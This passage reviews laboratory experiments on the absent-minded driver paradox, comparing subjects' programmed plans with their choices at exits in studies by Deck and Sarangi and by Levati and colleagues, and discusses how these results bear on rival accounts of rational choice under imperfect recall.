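Levati and colleagues came close to doing this. They used three of the same maps, with every payoff multiplied by ten, and let subjects take as long as they liked to set an exit probability. In the two groups that had to rely on memory, the average probabilities were about 56% on (1, 5, 2), 54% on (2, 5, 3) and 71% on (3, 5, 1). The hurried students' exit rates had been 65%, 77% and 69%. The unhurried subjects left less often on the paradox maps and distinguished them more clearly from the expected exit map, which suggests that haste contributed to the hurried students'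 exits. But the unhurried subjects had also practised for 15 minutes and had already made plans for the same maps, so the time limit was not the only difference.

Levati and colleagues also suggested that asking people whether to exit to the right may make them more inclined to leave. That might raise exit rates everywhere, but it would not explain the difference between (1, 4, 3) and (2, 5, 4). Their own experiment included no expected stay map, so it does not show whether people with time to think would still leave the road on (2, 5, 4).

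## Whether the subjects' plans and actions conflicted

A subject's decision to take the first exit conflicts with their plan only if they would have chosen differently in the bar. To find out what subjects would have planned, Deck and Sarangi ended each session with the programming phase. Subjects saw four maps, one at a time and with no time limit, and made one choice per map that applied to both exits. The instructions asked them to imagine a futuristic car that drives itself but cannot detect its position on the highway, so its owner must program it to leave at every exit or at none. Such a car can never take the second exit, which bothered many subjects, who could still see the $5 there on the screen.

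The four maps were (2, 5, 3), (3, 5, 1), (1, 5, 2) and (2, 5, 4), all of which the subjects knew from the decision phase. The first 11 subjects were mistakenly given (2, 4, 3) instead of (1, 5, 2), so at most 43 people made a plan for (1, 5, 2), the map closest to the original problem.

The best program depends only on whether the first exit or the end of the road pays more. Half the subjects chose correctly on all four maps, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Another 20% were right on three, 20% on two and 9% on one. About 22% of the choices were wrong, which is a lot for an untimed choice between, say, $2 and $3. Some subjects who did badly in the pilot runs said they were flustered because they thought they had just failed the memory test.

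Deck and Sarangi then compared each subject's program with where they had ended up in the decision phase. On (2, 5, 3), 31% had ended up where they later programmed the car to go, while 57% had left at the first exit but later programmed the car to stay. On (1, 5, 2), the figures were 24% and 54%. These majorities are Deck and Sarangi's most direct evidence of the paradox.

Careless tapping in the decision phase is unlikely to account for all of this. The percentages for (2, 5, 3) imply that 29 of the 51 subjects planned to stay but took the first exit. At most 41 subjects can have planned to stay, so at least 71% of those who planned to stay took the first exit, compared with the 50% expected from random tapping.

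The result on (2, 5, 4) is more damaging to Deck and Sarangi's interpretation. Staying is better on this map both in the bar and at an exit, yet only 30% of subjects ended up where they planned, about the same as on the paradox maps. Deck and Sarangi do not report how many subjects planned to stay and then took the first exit, but their other figures imply that between 34% and 52% did. The reasoning in the paradox does not explain why these subjects exited, and whatever does explain it could have had the same effect on the paradox maps. On (3, 5, 1), where exiting is better at both stages, 73% ended up where they planned.

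### A plan that could not include randomising

Levati and colleagues objected that the two phases offered different options. In the decision phase, subjects could randomise afresh at each viewing, which amounts to a behavioural strategy. In the programming phase, they could at most toss a coin before choosing a program, which is a mixed strategy. A subject could therefore choose differently in the two phases without being inconsistent.

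Suppose a subject wants to follow the best behavioural plan on (1, 5, 2), which is to exit with probability 1/3 and is worth about $2.33. The car can't exit at random, so the subject programs it to stay, for $2. In the decision phase, the subject would leave at the first exit 33% of the time, leave at the second 22% of the time and reach the end only 44% of the time. Deck and Sarangi's comparison would show a mismatch more than half the time, even though the subject never changed their mind.

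The table shows how often such a consistent randomiser would end up where they had programmed the car to go.

| Map | Best program | Consistent randomiser | Actual subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 2) | Stay | 44% | 24% |
| (2, 5, 3) | Stay | 56% | 31% |
| (2, 5, 4) | Stay | 100% | 30% |
| (3, 5, 1) | Exit | 75% | 73% |

The objection could explain the whole mismatch on (3, 5, 1) but none of it on (2, 5, 4), where the best plan is never to exit. Consistent randomisers would account for up to 33 of the 54 percentage points of subjects who planned to stay but took the first exit on (1, 5, 2), and up to 25 of the 57 on (2, 5, 3). Even these upper limits, which assume that every subject randomised in the best way, leave a substantial gap on both maps.

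The remaining gap has several possible causes, because the phases differed in other ways. Subjects were rushed and distracted only at the exits, and they made their plans last, after seeing each map twice. The plans were separate decisions with separate payment, so no subject made a plan and then abandoned it on the road.

### An experiment with the same choices at both stages

Levati and colleagues designed an experiment to remove the mismatch. They recruited 144 students in Jena, Germany, for sessions of about two hours. In the planning stage, which came first, participants filled an imaginary urn for each map with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The computer drew a ball at each exit the participant reached and put it back each time. In the action stage, participants saw 72 maps twice each and filled a new urn at every viewing, at their own pace. Many maps had the same payoffs and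 differed only in background colour, which made them hard to tell apart.

In half the sessions, Levati and colleagues induced forgetting by showing participants many maps. As in Deck and Sarangi's experiment, the first viewing of a map counted for the first exit and the second viewing for the second. In the other half, they imposed ignorance by having the computer decide at random which choice counted for which exit, so even someone with a perfect memory could not know which exit they were at. In half of the sessions of each type, they also asked participants to guess which exit they were at and to bet on the guess.

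Participants in the induced groups remembered very little. Someone who recognised every map could always continue past the first exit and always leave at the second, so their rates of leaving at the two exits would differ by 100 percentage points. After adjusting for how far into the session a choice came, Levati and colleagues found a difference of only 2 to 3 points, and they estimated true recall at 2–3%.

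Deck and Sarangi compared plans and actions on ten maps where the best plan mixes exiting and staying. On every map, participants in all four groups were less likely to stay at the exits than they had planned. On average, the probability of staying was 69.0% of the planned level in the induced groups and 85.1% in the imposed groups. The results for (1, 5, 2), with payoffs multiplied by ten, show the same contrast.

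| Group | Planned exit probability | Exit probability in the action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, with guesses | 34% | 60% |
| Induced, without guesses | 38% | 52% |
| Imposed, with guesses | 39% | 41% |
| Imposed, without guesses | 36% | 42% |

The planned probabilities are close to the best plan, which is to exit with probability 33%. They are also a fairer comparison for Deck and Sarangi's subjects, 65% of whom left at the first exit of this map. When people can plan to randomise, they plan to exit a little over a third of the time, so the limited programs alone do not explain the high exit rate.

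In the induced groups, the drop is close to the one-third reduction in staying that the action-stage rule implies. But the rule, on its most natural reading, implies the same reduction in the imposed groups, where the drop was less than half as large. It was smaller still on the five maps that are paradox maps in Deck and Sarangi's sense, which matter most for the original puzzle, though Levati and colleagues called all ten maps paradox trees. On those five, participants in the imposed groups stayed about 92% as often as they had planned, compared with 78% on the other five. In the group without guesses, part of the gap may also reflect the order of the stages. Participants there became less likely to stay as the session went on, by about 12 percentage points between the eleventh period and the last, although they could not tell from the time which exit they were at. This drift alone could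 produce most of that group's average gap of nine points. It could not explain Deck and Sarangi's gap, since their subjects planned last.

### Acting on a guess

Participants' guesses about which exit they were at may explain why the gap was larger in the induced groups. On (1, 5, 2), participants who had to rely on memory set an average exit probability of 35%, almost exactly what they had planned, when they guessed they were at the first exit, and 68% when they guessed the second. On the other nine maps, those who guessed the first exit stayed more often than planned. The whole gap in this group came from viewings at which participants thought they were at the second exit.

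Such guesses must have been common. Levati and colleagues' table puts 62.8% of guesses at the first exit, but its labels were probably swapped, because that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The overall exit probability on (1, 5, 2) was 60%, much closer to the 68% for second-exit guesses than to the 35% for first-exit guesses, and their regression implies that about 70% of guesses on the ten maps were for the second exit. If the labels were swapped, the participants tended to think they had seen a map before, as Deck and Sarangi suspected of their own subjects.

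In the imposed group, a guess was no better than a coin toss, but participants still set the probability of staying about 11 points lower when they guessed they were at the second exit. On the map (50, 10, 30), where exiting at once pays the most, 92% of their plans were to exit with certainty, but only 56% of their choices at the exits were. Staying is a mistake on this map unless a participant knows they are at the second exit, where it pays 30 instead of 10. Levati and colleagues concluded that people sometimes act as if they know which exit they are at.

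A person who guesses which exit they are at and acts on that guess can exit too often without the reasoning that Piccione and Rubinstein described, in which the driver weighs both possibilities and finds that exiting is better on average. Such guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the imposed group participants exited more than planned on some maps even when they guessed that they were at the first exit.

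### From behaviour to rational choice

Levati and colleagues concluded that people's real decisions under absent-mindedness can be time-inconsistent when they cannot commit to a plan. But Piccione and Rubinstein and their critics disagree about what a rational driver should do, so Aumann and colleagues could accept every result from Jena and reply that the participants reasoned badly, as people often do about probability. If plans and actions had matched perfectly, Piccione and Rubinstein could have replied that participants were repeating their plans out of habit.

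The experiments also do not settle the premise on which the two sides disagree. Each choice in the action stage applied to only one exit, as Aumann and colleagues assume. But Piccione and Rubinstein asked whether someone who changes their mind now should expect to do the same when the situation recurs. A subject might reasonably expect this even though the second choice is formally separate. Deck and Sarangi did not ask subjects in either experiment what they expected to do at the other exit.

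Participants also had little to lose by departing from the best plan. Under Aumann and colleagues' premises, departing at only one exit doesn't lower the expected payoff, and changing the probability at both exits lowers it only slightly. On (1, 5, 2), exiting with probability 5/9 instead of 1/3 lowers the expected payoff from about 2.33 to 2.19, a difference of about one euro cent at the exchange rate in Jena. A participant could have understood the problem and not bothered to find the best answer.

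In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguished two meanings of "time inconsistency". The driver's evaluation of a strategy changes on the road, which seems to give him a reason to abandon it, but Rabinowicz argued that this danger is "only apparent". His diagnosis resembles that of Aumann and colleagues, although his analysis differs somewhat.

As with the forgetful passenger's ticket, the driver's evaluation of the trip can change while his plan stays the same. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein quote a similar case from Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, in which the driver on the original map would accept 4/3 to give up the trip when he is in the bar, but not when he is at an exit. An experimenter could test for this change by asking subjects at both stages what they would accept to give up the trip. Deck and Sarangi measured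 only exits, as did Levati and colleagues, so their results concern changes in what people do. If Rabinowicz is right, a change in evaluation cannot justify those changes, and they need another explanation, such as a mistaken guess about which exit one has reached.

Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the driver's problem had a single right answer. They wrote that decision theory and game theory "cannot give sharp answers" to problems like this, which people can reasonably analyse in several ways. Experiments can help to show which of these ways people use, but choosing one as the standard of rationality requires an argument about what the driver controls and what he should believe.

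### Whether anyone has to forget

Economists also use absent-mindedness to describe people whose memories work well. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, uses it to represent negotiators who cannot adjust their choices to the exact stage of a negotiation. For example, a committee's mandate may list the proposals it can accept but make no exception for the last round. The members know the date, but their rule is the same every day. This can help them, because a committee that would reject a poor offer even at the deadline may get a better one. Piccione and Rubinstein allowed for something similar in their original article, noting that a driver might picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth.

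If absent-mindedness means following one rule at every stage, an experimenter can reproduce it with the programmed car, without making anyone forget. But the car can't be used to test whether plans and actions conflict, because nobody reconsiders the program at an exit. That test requires people to choose at an exit without knowing which exit it is.

Levati and colleagues' imposed groups met this condition without relying on forgetting, since the computer decided which exit each choice applied to. Forgetting was still useful, because a participant who recognised a map at its second viewing could have made sure to choose "stay" once and "exit" once, and so earned the average of the two exit payoffs. On each of the ten maps, that is more than a driver can earn with any single exit probability. Levati and colleagues therefore kept the long series of similar maps to make it hard to match the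 two choices for a map.
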